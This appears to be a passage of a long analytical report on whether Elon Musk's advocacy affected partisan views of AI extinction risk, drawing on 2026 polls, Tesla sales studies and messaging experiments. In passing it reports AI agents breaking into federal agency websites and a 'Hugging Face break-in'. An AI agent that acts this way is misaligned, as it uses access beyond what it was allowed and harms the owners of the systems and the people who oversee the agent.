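In 2023 Democratic leaders disliked Musk but did not reject his warning, and no Republican president had called it a fraud. Now Trump had told his supporters that AI extinction risk was a hoax and grouped it with climate change, which already divided the parties. Sanders, meanwhile, was proposing a ban on superintelligence. If voters followed these leaders, fear of AI would become a Democratic position, the reverse of what people who worried about Musk's influence had expected.

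A president also influences his party's voters far more than a businessman does. Republicans who pay attention to politics heard Musk say that Amodei was right and Trump say that Amodei was part of a conspiracy, and most of them had voted for Trump. Any change in opinion after 14 September could therefore be a response to Trump or to the break-ins, and would be very hard to attribute to Musk.

The news reports on the dispute do not connect it to Musk's spending on the November midterm elections, so it is unclear whether he used any of that money to influence AI policy.

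### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September Trump invited the heads of the main AI companies to lunch. He posted the seating chart, which showed Huang on his right and Musk on his left (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Amodei also attended, two weeks after Trump had denounced him.

OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three federal agencies, and on the Monday it cancelled the release of its latest model, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Trump promised never to stifle AI, but he also announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord on reviewing it. The companies agreed to independent audits and to safeguards against AI systems hacking other computers, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards*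 (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. This was a considerable concession from a president who had called the danger a hoax, even if he called the arrangement "self-policing".

The accord relied on the industry rather than a regulator, as Musk had asked in July, but it differed from both his plan and Amodei's in other ways.

| | Musk's peer review | Amodei's plan for pacing AI | The White House accord |
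|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Rival AI companies | Independent evaluators working inside the company | The companies themselves and outside auditors |
| What the checkers can see | The finished model, for a week or two before release | The company's training and safety procedures | Not announced on the day |
| Does it slow AI down? | Only if a rival raises an alarm | Yes, that is the purpose | No, Trump ruled out limits |
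| What the government does | Steps in if a company ignores a problem | Waives antitrust law, then seeks international agreement | Relies on existing powers, such as those of the FBI |

Amodei's plan is the most demanding of the three. Evaluators inside a company might have caught the Hugging Face break-in as it happened, but competitors waiting for a finished model could not have. There is no account of what Musk said over lunch. He may have helped persuade Trump to support outside audits, but so might Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the hacked agencies or the members of Congress demanding oversight.

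*“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) records what Musk said afterwards, standing beside Trump outside the West Wing. He praised "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me" and predicted an age of abundance with a universal high income. He said everyone in the world would get better medical care than he did. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Musk answered that jobs had always changed. He had told Minton Beddoes much the same in July, but he had also said then that people would probably lose control. Someone who saw only the White House clip would have thought he was simply enthusiastic about AI.

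### "Super intelligence"

Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" because Trump had decided to rename the technology. In September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all American government documents would from then on use "super" instead of "artificial". He later told reporters that the technology was "not artificial". Stanciuc reported that Trump signed the name into policy on the day of the lunch.

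On 4 October an X user asked Musk whether he would rename his AI unit to match. The unit had been called SpaceXAI since its merger into SpaceX, and the new name would be SpaceXSI. Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change" (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*), but gave no date. Fox Business presented the change as following a directive from Trump (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

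It was a small favour and perhaps partly a joke. But researchers already used "superintelligence" for a machine far cleverer than people, which Bostrom had warned about in his book and FLI wanted to ban in its 2025 statement. Under Trump's policy the word covers every chatbot, including the one his administration launched on the day of the lunch to help people use government services. Musk went along with the new meaning in a single post, although he understood the older one better than almost anyone in politics. Someone who hears that activists want to ban superintelligence may now think they want to ban the government's chatbot.

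Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to investigate parts of the danger his administration was publicly calling a hoax. The group has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the way companies report break-ins (TechRadar, 2026, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). Its findings are due in early 2027.

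### The *Tablet* interview

Musk kept giving the warning, including in his October interview with Walter Isaacson. On 1 December *Tablet*, an American Jewish magazine, released an hour-long conversation with him as the first episode of a podcast about AI and religion. Kommersant reported that he named uncontrolled AI as one of three things that could destroy civilisation, along with a natural disaster and a world war. He gave no figure, saying only that the chance was not zero.

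In Huxiu's edited translation, Musk says that people may turn out to be the boot loader for digital superintelligence, meaning the short program that starts a computer and then hands over to a much larger one. He argues that humans should remain as a backup, because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His preferred future is the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where immensely intelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

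Musk also mentioned an alternative to curiosity, the goal he usually recommends for AI. Years ago, at a safety conference in Puerto Rico, he heard someone suggest that AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, and he still likes the idea. This goal at least includes people directly, whereas curiosity only makes them interesting to study. But someone would have to specify how to add up freedom and how to weigh one person's against another's, and people have never agreed on how to do that.

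The published selection contains nothing about Trump, the slowdown or peer review. Musk said rivalry between countries may not matter much once superintelligence arrives, and compared that rivalry to chimpanzee troops fighting and making up while humans take notes. One of Trump's main arguments against slowing down was that America had to beat China.

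## What polls show about party and fear of AI

Polls do not suggest that Musk made fear of AI a Republican cause. Republicans were already more worried about AI than Democrats when he switched to their side in 2022, and by June 2025 they no longer were. However, pollsters ask about AI in several ways, and the answers can move in different directions. Someone can dislike AI in daily life without expecting it to kill everyone, or want strict rules but distrust the government that would write them.

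### Worry about AI in daily life

The longest series by party comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party. In 2021, 31% of Democrats and 37% of all adults were mainly concerned, so the Republican figure must have been in the low to mid 40s. By 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were mainly concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, based on interviews with 5,023 adults in June 2025. Chance can shift each party's figure by two or three points in a sample that size, so the nine-point fall among Republicans is real, but the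 one-point gap in 2025 is too small to show a difference between the parties.

Musk declared his support for the Republicans in May 2022, bought Twitter that October and signed the pause letter in March 2023. Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap barely changed. Democrats became more worried about AI even as they turned against Musk. Nearly all of the rise among adults overall came between 2022 and 2023, when concern went from 38% to 52% (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Most Americans discovered ChatGPT during that time, which is a much likelier cause than Musk's change of party.

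The total has hardly changed since then and was 52% in June 2026. But at least up to 2025, the share fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). An earlier question in that survey had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks", which might have made people more likely to express concern. YouGov therefore surveyed 1,000 citizens the following week. This time it asked about extinction before asking about a pause, and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

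The figure was 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov (2023). YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The figure was lowest when Musk was most prominent in Trump's government, and it had recovered a month after he left. Of all the national poll results, this looks most like evidence that Musk discredited the warning. But the June survey had a margin of error of about four points, so much of the difference could be chance. If Musk caused the dip, it should also have been concentrated among Democrats, which can't be determined from the totals. Meanwhile, people were turning against AI in general. The share expecting it to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June.

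Democrats and Republicans feared extinction from AI at similar rates in 2023. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reported a YouGov poll from that August in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. On Pew's question about AI in daily life that year, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be worried. Most of that extra worry must have been about something other than extinction, perhaps including the political bias that Musk and Tucker Carlson had complained about.

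Three years later the parties were still close. In a YouGov survey from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned that AI would end the human race. The margin of error was 3.8 points for all 1,099 respondents, but about seven points for the 362 Democrats and for the 309 Republicans, so the four-point gap between the parties could be due to chance.

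Grouping people by ideology instead of party gives a different result. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than the gap between the parties. The gap may also have opened after the spring survey. In either case, liberals, the Americans least likely to admire Musk, became much more worried about the danger he warns of, while conservatives' concern barely changed.

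### After Trump called it a hoax

The best evidence by party since Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 is a poll that YouGov began four days later for *The Economist*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But the question covered AI's risks in general, so some of those Democrats may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction.

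The gap also depends on counting only the strongest answer. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, and it called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue. Both results can be right, because nearly everyone may see some risk while Democrats more often think it is grave. But the two polls count different answers, so the difference between them can't be treated as Trump's effect.

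Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure in the spring was far lower, at 45%, but the two polls asked different questions. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, and 18% of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure.

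Quinnipiac also found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, and 9% did not. If Republicans are about three in ten adults, those opponents would make up less than a third of the party even if all of them were Republicans. Most of the president's own voters therefore seem to have disagreed with his statement two weeks earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was himself.

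Other polls from that autumn give only national totals. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Just before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

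In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew had found almost exactly the same share in February, before the summer's break-ins (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

### Confidence in government and companies

The gap between the parties has reversed most sharply on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that it could. In February 2026, when Pew Research Center interviewed 5,119 adults, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to its report *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

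Democrats still had faith in regulation itself, but trust in both parties depended on who would do the regulating. Anderson and Bishop found that in a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do it. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. In the spring of 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of AI.

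Republicans and Democrats have also split over AI companies. In 2024, about six in ten in each party lacked confidence in them. By 2026, the share was 53% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, which covers a yearly survey of corporate reputations, reports a similar split over particular firms. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and Musk's X also widened.

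The OpenAI result counts against the idea that Republicans take their view of AI from Musk. Over those two years, he publicly accused OpenAI of betraying its mission and sued it, so Republicans who followed him should have come to view the company less favorably. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, has a partisan gap of only one point. A company's relations with Trump predict its partisan gap better than its relations with Musk do.

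### Which party people trust on AI

None of these pollsters asked voters which party they associate with fear of AI, so the polls don't directly measure whether voters see that fear as partisan. The closest question was which party would handle AI better. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 20% said the Republicans and 19% said the Democrats. A third said neither was any good and 24% said they were about the same, according to the NBC report that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. Six weeks later, nearly all of the roughly 1,000 voters in a Fox News poll picked a party, and Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error.

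Those two polls also differ on AI's popularity. NBC found that 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Fox found higher figures for both, 43% and 54%, because it left few people undecided. In Fox's poll, 53% of Republicans liked AI and 61% of Democrats disliked it. In February, *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) had concluded from earlier polls that AI was not yet a partisan issue. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but it was out of date by the autumn.

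Voters may have no party in mind because they seldom think about AI when they vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### How the parties see Musk

Most Democrats dislike Musk, as they would have to if they were to reject the warning because of him. In January 2026, 8% of Democrats, 26% of independents and 67% of Republicans had a favourable view of him, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a survey of 1,133 citizens with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Among Democrats, 72% had a *very* unfavourable view. In May 2023, YouGov had found favourable ratings of 40% among Democrats and 74% among Republicans. Two polls so far apart can't show how much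 of the fall among Democrats came in 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump, and how much in 2025, when he worked for Trump. YouGov also did the January interviews during the scandal over Grok's undressed images, which probably lowered his ratings.

People can dislike Musk without seeing him as a conservative. When YouGov asked people which words on a list described him, only 51% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans chose "right-wing", while 62% of Democrats chose "corrupt". Some respondents may not have ticked every word they thought applied. But Musk can lead people to associate a warning with a party only if they associate him with one, and many respondents did not make that link even after his time in government.

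### How the predictions did

If Musk's followers had adopted his warning, or his opponents had rejected it, Republicans would have become more concerned relative to Democrats. If he had made the warning look insincere, concern would have fallen in both parties. The table lists the Republican figure first in each pair, except in the last row, which compares conservatives with liberals.

| What people said | Earlier | Later | Gap then | Gap later |
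|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: 59% / 46% | June 2025: 50% / 51% | +13 | −1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024: 70% / 54% | February 2026: 61% / 74% | +16 | −13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024: 60% / 59% | February 2026: 53% / 65% | +1 | −12 |
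| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 2023: 45% / 42% | 2026: 44% / 61% | +3 | −17 |

Every gap moved towards Democrats. The two rows on confidence are of little use for judging the effect of Musk's warning, but the first and last rows are reasonable tests of it, and all three predictions fail both. Worry did not rise among Republicans as Musk joined them, or fall among Democrats as they came to detest him.

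Musk might still have influenced people in the opposite direction. Republicans who admire him may have followed his actions rather than his warnings. He builds AI, sells it and promises an age of abundance, so a follower could easily conclude that it is fairly safe. Democrats may fear AI more because a man they consider corrupt is building it. The head of the firm behind the reputation survey told Axios that Americans were dividing over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy", a word for rule by technology tycoons. Both explanations fit the figures, but the same pattern could have arisen without Musk, since Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg also build AI and have courted Trump.

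The timing of the polls doesn't show which explanation is right. Musk's endorsement of Trump, Trump's victory and the start of his AI policy all fall between Pew's party figures for 2023 and those for 2025, so any cause that began in 2024 would produce the same pattern. Some of the change may also come from people switching parties rather than changing their minds about AI. Democrats might also be even more worried today if somebody they liked had been giving the warning. There is a little evidence against that last idea, because independents like Musk more than Democrats do but were 14 points less likely than Democrats to fear that AI would end the human race in YouGov's spring survey.

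### Other explanations

The change of president explains more of the shift in opinion than any other factor. By March 2025, two months after Trump took office and before he published his AI plan, Republicans already trusted the government to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Partisans tend to trust a government run by their own side, and opinion on the budget deficit shifted in the same way when the presidency changed hands. But the change of president can't explain why Democratic concern rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

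Trump's enthusiasm for AI probably reassured Republicans further. In the reputation survey, 44% of them said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In the Fox News poll, 57% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement had a favourable view of AI, compared with 53% of all Republicans. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the poll still suggests that most of Trump's base doesn't share Steve Bannon's dislike of AI.

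Fear of job loss is a plausible reason for Democrats' concern about AI. In early 2026, half of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The survey had 1,330 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points for the full sample (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), up from 56% a year earlier (GovTech, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026).

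YouGov's figures don't show the same rise in personal worry. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026. Job fears can't explain why the gap in Pew's series closed unless they rose in one party and fell in the other. Politics could also be shaping views of AI, with Democrats expecting worse from it because Trump is in charge of it.

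Data centres are a newer grievance. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area and 21% were in favour. This grievance could make people in either party dislike AI, but they can object to higher electricity bills without accepting arguments about extinction.

Wider use of AI may have complicated opinion further. About half of adults now use chatbots, and the share who have heard a lot about AI has risen from 26% in 2022 to about half, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often feared that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Age explains part of that difference, since younger people worry more about extinction. By June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society by 51% to 27%. People who use AI may therefore fear extinction more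 but worry less about everyday life, which is another reason to treat the two concerns separately. Little of this use involves Musk's own chatbot, Grok, which at most about one adult in ten uses.

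## Tests of whether Musk's name changes minds

National polls can't separate Musk's influence from everything else that changed in the same few years. Researchers can get closer by comparing people who lived through the same events but had different reasons to react to Musk, as economists have done in research on cars. A better test is to give people the same words with and without his name. Nobody seems to have done this for AI extinction risk, though a few experiments have been similar.

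### How many Teslas Musk's politics cost

Tesla sold best in Democratic areas, so Musk's turn to the right risked offending his own customers. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many he lost. Tesla's sales could also have suffered from ageing models or better competitors, but most such causes apply across the country. The economists therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in sales in Republican counties from the change in Democratic ones. If sales fell by ten cars in a Democratic county and by four in a similar Republican one, national causes could explain a drop of four in both, and the additional six in the Democratic county would need a cause that bothered Democrats in particular.

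The data covered monthly new registrations of electric and hybrid cars in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025. The economists ranked counties by the Democrats' average share of the vote in the last two presidential elections, and counted new Teslas per 10,000 registered vehicles to compare large counties with small ones. They compared registrations before and after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

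The subtraction gives the right answer only if Tesla sales would have followed the same trend in both kinds of county without Musk. But before October 2022, sales were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. That pattern reversed soon after the purchase. The reversal is good evidence that something put Democrats off Teslas, but the simple method can't measure how many sales Tesla lost as a result.

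The economists worked around this in two ways. In one, they assumed that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. Before the break, monthly Tesla sales per 10,000 vehicles would have grown by about 0.15 cars more each month in a wholly Democratic county than in a wholly Republican one. Afterwards, they would have grown by about 0.05 less. That change of 0.2 cars accumulated each month, so by April 2025, thirty months later, the Democratic county would have been buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the old trend implied.

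The economists also compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. Before the break, Democrats' interest in Teslas and in those other cars had grown at roughly the same rate, which gives this comparison a sounder baseline. Afterward, Democratic counties bought fewer Teslas and more of the other cars. The straight-line estimates suggested that drivers were switching almost one for one. Each driver who switches widens the gap between Teslas and other cars by two, so the economists halved the gap to estimate the number of lost Tesla sales.

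Gillingham and colleagues express the lost sales as a percentage of the cars Tesla sold. Dividing the number of lost sales by that percentage gives actual sales, and adding the lost sales to that figure gives what Tesla would have sold if Musk had stayed out of politics.

| October 2022 to April 2025 | Straight-line method | Comparison with other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Lost Tesla sales | 1.024 million | 1.255 million |
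| Loss as a share of actual sales | 67% | 83% |
| Actual sales this implies | 1.53 million | 1.51 million |
| Sales without the effect | 2.55 million | 2.77 million |

Both methods imply that Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars. It lost 40 to 45% of the sales it could have made. The effect had grown by the first quarter of 2025, while Musk was running DOGE. Without the effect, monthly sales that quarter would have been about 150% higher, so Tesla was selling two cars for every five it might have sold.

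### Objections to the million

Car analysts and pollsters already believed that Musk's politics had hurt Tesla's sales, as Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) pointed out, and the study estimated that the loss was large. *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong*, from the clean-energy site CleanTechnica, instead blamed an aging range of models, more competition, other bad press and the fact that many likely buyers already had a Tesla. It then conceded that the estimate "does sound about right".

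Most of those causes should have hurt Tesla in Republican counties too, and if they did, the method removes their effect. The last is harder to rule out, because Democratic counties had more Teslas to begin with and would have run out of new customers first. Neither method could separate that from disgust with Musk. But markets usually fill up gradually, and this trend turned soon after the Twitter purchase. The decline also seems to have sped up in late 2024, when Musk was campaigning for Trump.

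The straight-line method also assumes that Democratic counties would have kept pulling ahead at the same pace for another two and a half years, but sales of new products rarely grow so steadily.

Both estimates assume that Musk had no effect on Republicans. The economists checked this against a YouGov poll from March 2025. Among people who had voted Democratic, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't have or want a Tesla, and 2% said he was a reason to have one. Among Republican voters, 7% said he put them off and 3% said he attracted them. Allowing for those answers changes the estimated loss by 8% at most. The evidence that Musk reduced Tesla's sales therefore looks strong, though the exact number of cars is less certain.

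Germany offered a cleaner test than the United States. In December 2024 Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), and German searches for his name together with the party's rose sharply. His endorsement of Trump in July had produced no similar rise there. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) compared Tesla registrations across Germany's 400 districts. Before the AfD endorsement, registrations in left-leaning and right-leaning districts had moved in parallel, unlike in the American data, and Musk held no post in the German government that could also have affected sales. After it, registrations in right-leaning districts rose by up to 30% relative to left-leaning ones.

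That figure measures a gap between districts, and total sales fell. Buggle and colleagues estimate that Tesla lost about 13,000 sales in the first half of 2025, leaving its sales 63% below what they would otherwise have been. If every lost buyer had chosen another electric car, the true loss would be half as large.

### What people said they would buy

*Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025) describes surveys by Alexandra Flores of Williams College and her colleagues, which asked people directly about views that county sales figures can't show. In August 2023, the researchers asked 633 Americans about 30 ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Buying an electric car divided liberals from conservatives more than any other option.

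In four more surveys, from November 2023 to March 2025, the researchers asked a random half of the participants how likely they were to buy an "electric vehicle" next time, and the other half how likely they were to buy a "Tesla". Conservatives were unlikely to buy either. Liberals were keen on electric cars but about as unlikely as conservatives to buy a Tesla, and their reluctance to buy one grew over the period. From May 2024 the researchers also asked people how likeable, trustworthy and competent they found Musk. The liberals who thought worst of him were the most put off by the word "Tesla".

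People don't always buy what they say they will. The researchers also randomly assigned the word "Tesla" but not people's opinions of Musk, so liberals who dislike him may differ from other liberals in ways that also affect their choice of car. Still, the surveys and the sales data both indicate that Musk drove liberals away without bringing conservatives in. CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025), published by the university of one of the researchers, notes that liberals, whom Musk had offended, are the Americans most inclined to buy electric cars.

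### From cars to beliefs

If Musk could put Democrats off Teslas, he could presumably also put them off an idea, but the two cases differ. Unlike agreeing that AI could kill everyone, buying a Tesla gives Musk money and lets the neighbours infer something about the buyer. Tesla buyers also know whose company makes the car, whereas many people who hear that AI is dangerous don't know that Musk thinks so.

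The biggest difference is that only Musk's company makes Teslas, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's staff have also given the warning. Democrats who gave up on Tesla mostly bought an electric or hybrid car from another company, so they kept most of the idea behind Musk's product. A Democrat who can't stand Musk can likewise accept the warning from Hinton, and the rise in liberals' fear of extinction suggests that many did something similar.

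Support for electric cars in general did fall a little. In California, Gillingham and colleagues found almost no switching from Teslas to other cars that met the state's clean-car rules, which suggests that many people bought ordinary hybrids instead. In Flores's surveys, liberals became slightly less willing to buy any electric car. Musk may similarly have made some Democrats less receptive to the extinction warning, but the polls would not show it if break-ins and distrust of Trump were raising their fear by more.

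The evidence from car sales is more discouraging for anyone who hoped Musk would win over the right. NBC polls cited in the Yale study show that the share of Republicans with a positive view of him rose from 30% in August 2021 to 75% in March 2025, but Tesla sales in Republican counties only continued their slow climb. However, conservatives had never cared for electric cars and were already worried about AI when he joined them, so his warning about AI should have been easier for them to accept.

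German Tesla owners in left-leaning districts were no quicker to sell their cars than owners elsewhere. Buggle and colleagues think this is because selling a car costs an owner more than not buying it would have, and a bumper sticker is a cheaper way to disown Musk. People can change their minds about AI without spending any money, but they also have less reason to be embarrassed by a belief than by a car, because others can't see it.

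### Three executives and a break-in

The message-testing firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike the script they are hearing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

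The script began with familiar complaints about jobs, children, privacy and data centres, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six proposed regulations. In July it used warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now found it plausible.

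The July result is the opposite of what people feared. They worried that Musk's name would work as a Republican cue, making conservatives more receptive to the warning and liberals less so. Trump can't have caused the difference by calling the danger a hoax, because he didn't do that until September.

But participants heard the three names together. Liberals may have trusted Amodei, whose company had clashed with Trump, and ignored Musk. Conservatives may distrust technology executives in general, or may have found unconvincing the argument that a company is credible because it fears its own product. Any of these would produce the same dial readings, whatever people thought of Musk.

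The improvement in August is also hard to explain. Between rounds, the firm also changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a weak line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. A vivid story may persuade people more than a list of names, whoever is on the list. Engagious gives neither the number of participants in these focus groups nor their scores, so nobody can work out how much of the difference was due to chance.

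Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests, and no client appears to have identified itself. The client probably wanted regulation, since the firm rewrote the safety script to make it more persuasive and reported that the rival, optimistic script was full of weak arguments. The findings could still be right, but a sponsor looking for a winning message has little reason to pay to find out which of three executives made the old one less persuasive.

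The July participants supported all six regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that the names mattered less than they seem to. Conservatives disliked the phrase "more regulation" but accepted specific measures, such as government testing and an off switch. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

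### The same words in another voice

To measure what a name adds, researchers have to keep the words fixed and change only the speaker. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) did this with speeches on immigration in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* During the 2020 election, they played recordings to more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats. They used one speech in favour of immigrants and one against from each of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Some participants heard the president himself, while others heard an actor read the same words without learning whose they were.

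Some participants heard Obama or Trump pardon a turkey, as presidents do before Thanksgiving, to test whether people were reacting to what a president said or just to being reminded of him. A final group heard nothing, which made eleven groups in each party. Comparing the actor's listeners with the group that heard nothing gives the effect of the words, and comparing the president's listeners with the actor's gives the effect of the president's identity.

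Speeches in a president's own voice moved opinion roughly 2 to 8% toward their message, and in nearly every case most of that shift came from the text. Speeches about turkeys had no effect. A president's identity added to the effect only when he told his own party something it didn't expect, as when Trump spoke in favor of immigrants to Republicans. In those cases, his identity accounted for 44 to 60% of the shift.

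Afrouzi and colleagues explain this by saying that a speaker has more influence when the message is surprising coming from him and when the listener trusts him. As an example of the same effect outside a survey, they cite Larsen and others, who found that a video of Trump recommending the Covid vaccine on Fox News raised vaccination rates.

Musk met both conditions when he backed SB 1047, since Republicans trusted him and few people expected a Trump donor to support a Democrat's bill. That was his best chance, if he had one, to move conservatives. The experiment also suggests that he may not repel Democrats, since speeches were nearly as persuasive when the other side's president gave them. That conflicts with Nicholson's experiments, in which an opposing leader's endorsement pushed people away. The finding about speeches may not apply to Musk, though, because a speech several paragraphs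 long gives listeners something to think about besides the speaker, and most people see Musk's views in a headline.

Experiments on opinions of AI itself have mostly used uncontroversial messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 Americans that AI was either good or bad for the environment, and attributed the message to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by 29. The negative message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, which it hadn't mentioned. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. But scientists and journalists don't divide Americans the way Musk does, so we can infer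 little from this result about the effect of his name.

In late 2024 Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages without a famous speaker. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement most affected people who had started out hopeful. Opinions on AI were evidently still unsettled enough for a few paragraphs from an unknown politician to shift them.

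In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters real quotations about AI with the speakers' names removed. They did the study for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws. Pope Leo XIV's call for moral discernment drew the most agreement, at 60%. Republican senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as an enemy of the working man got 44%, and leading investor Marc Andreessen's praise of AI got 32%. None of the quotations came from Musk, and because no voters saw the names, the study can't show whether a speaker's name raises or lowers agreement. Showing the names to half of the sample would have tested this.

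### A video of Musk

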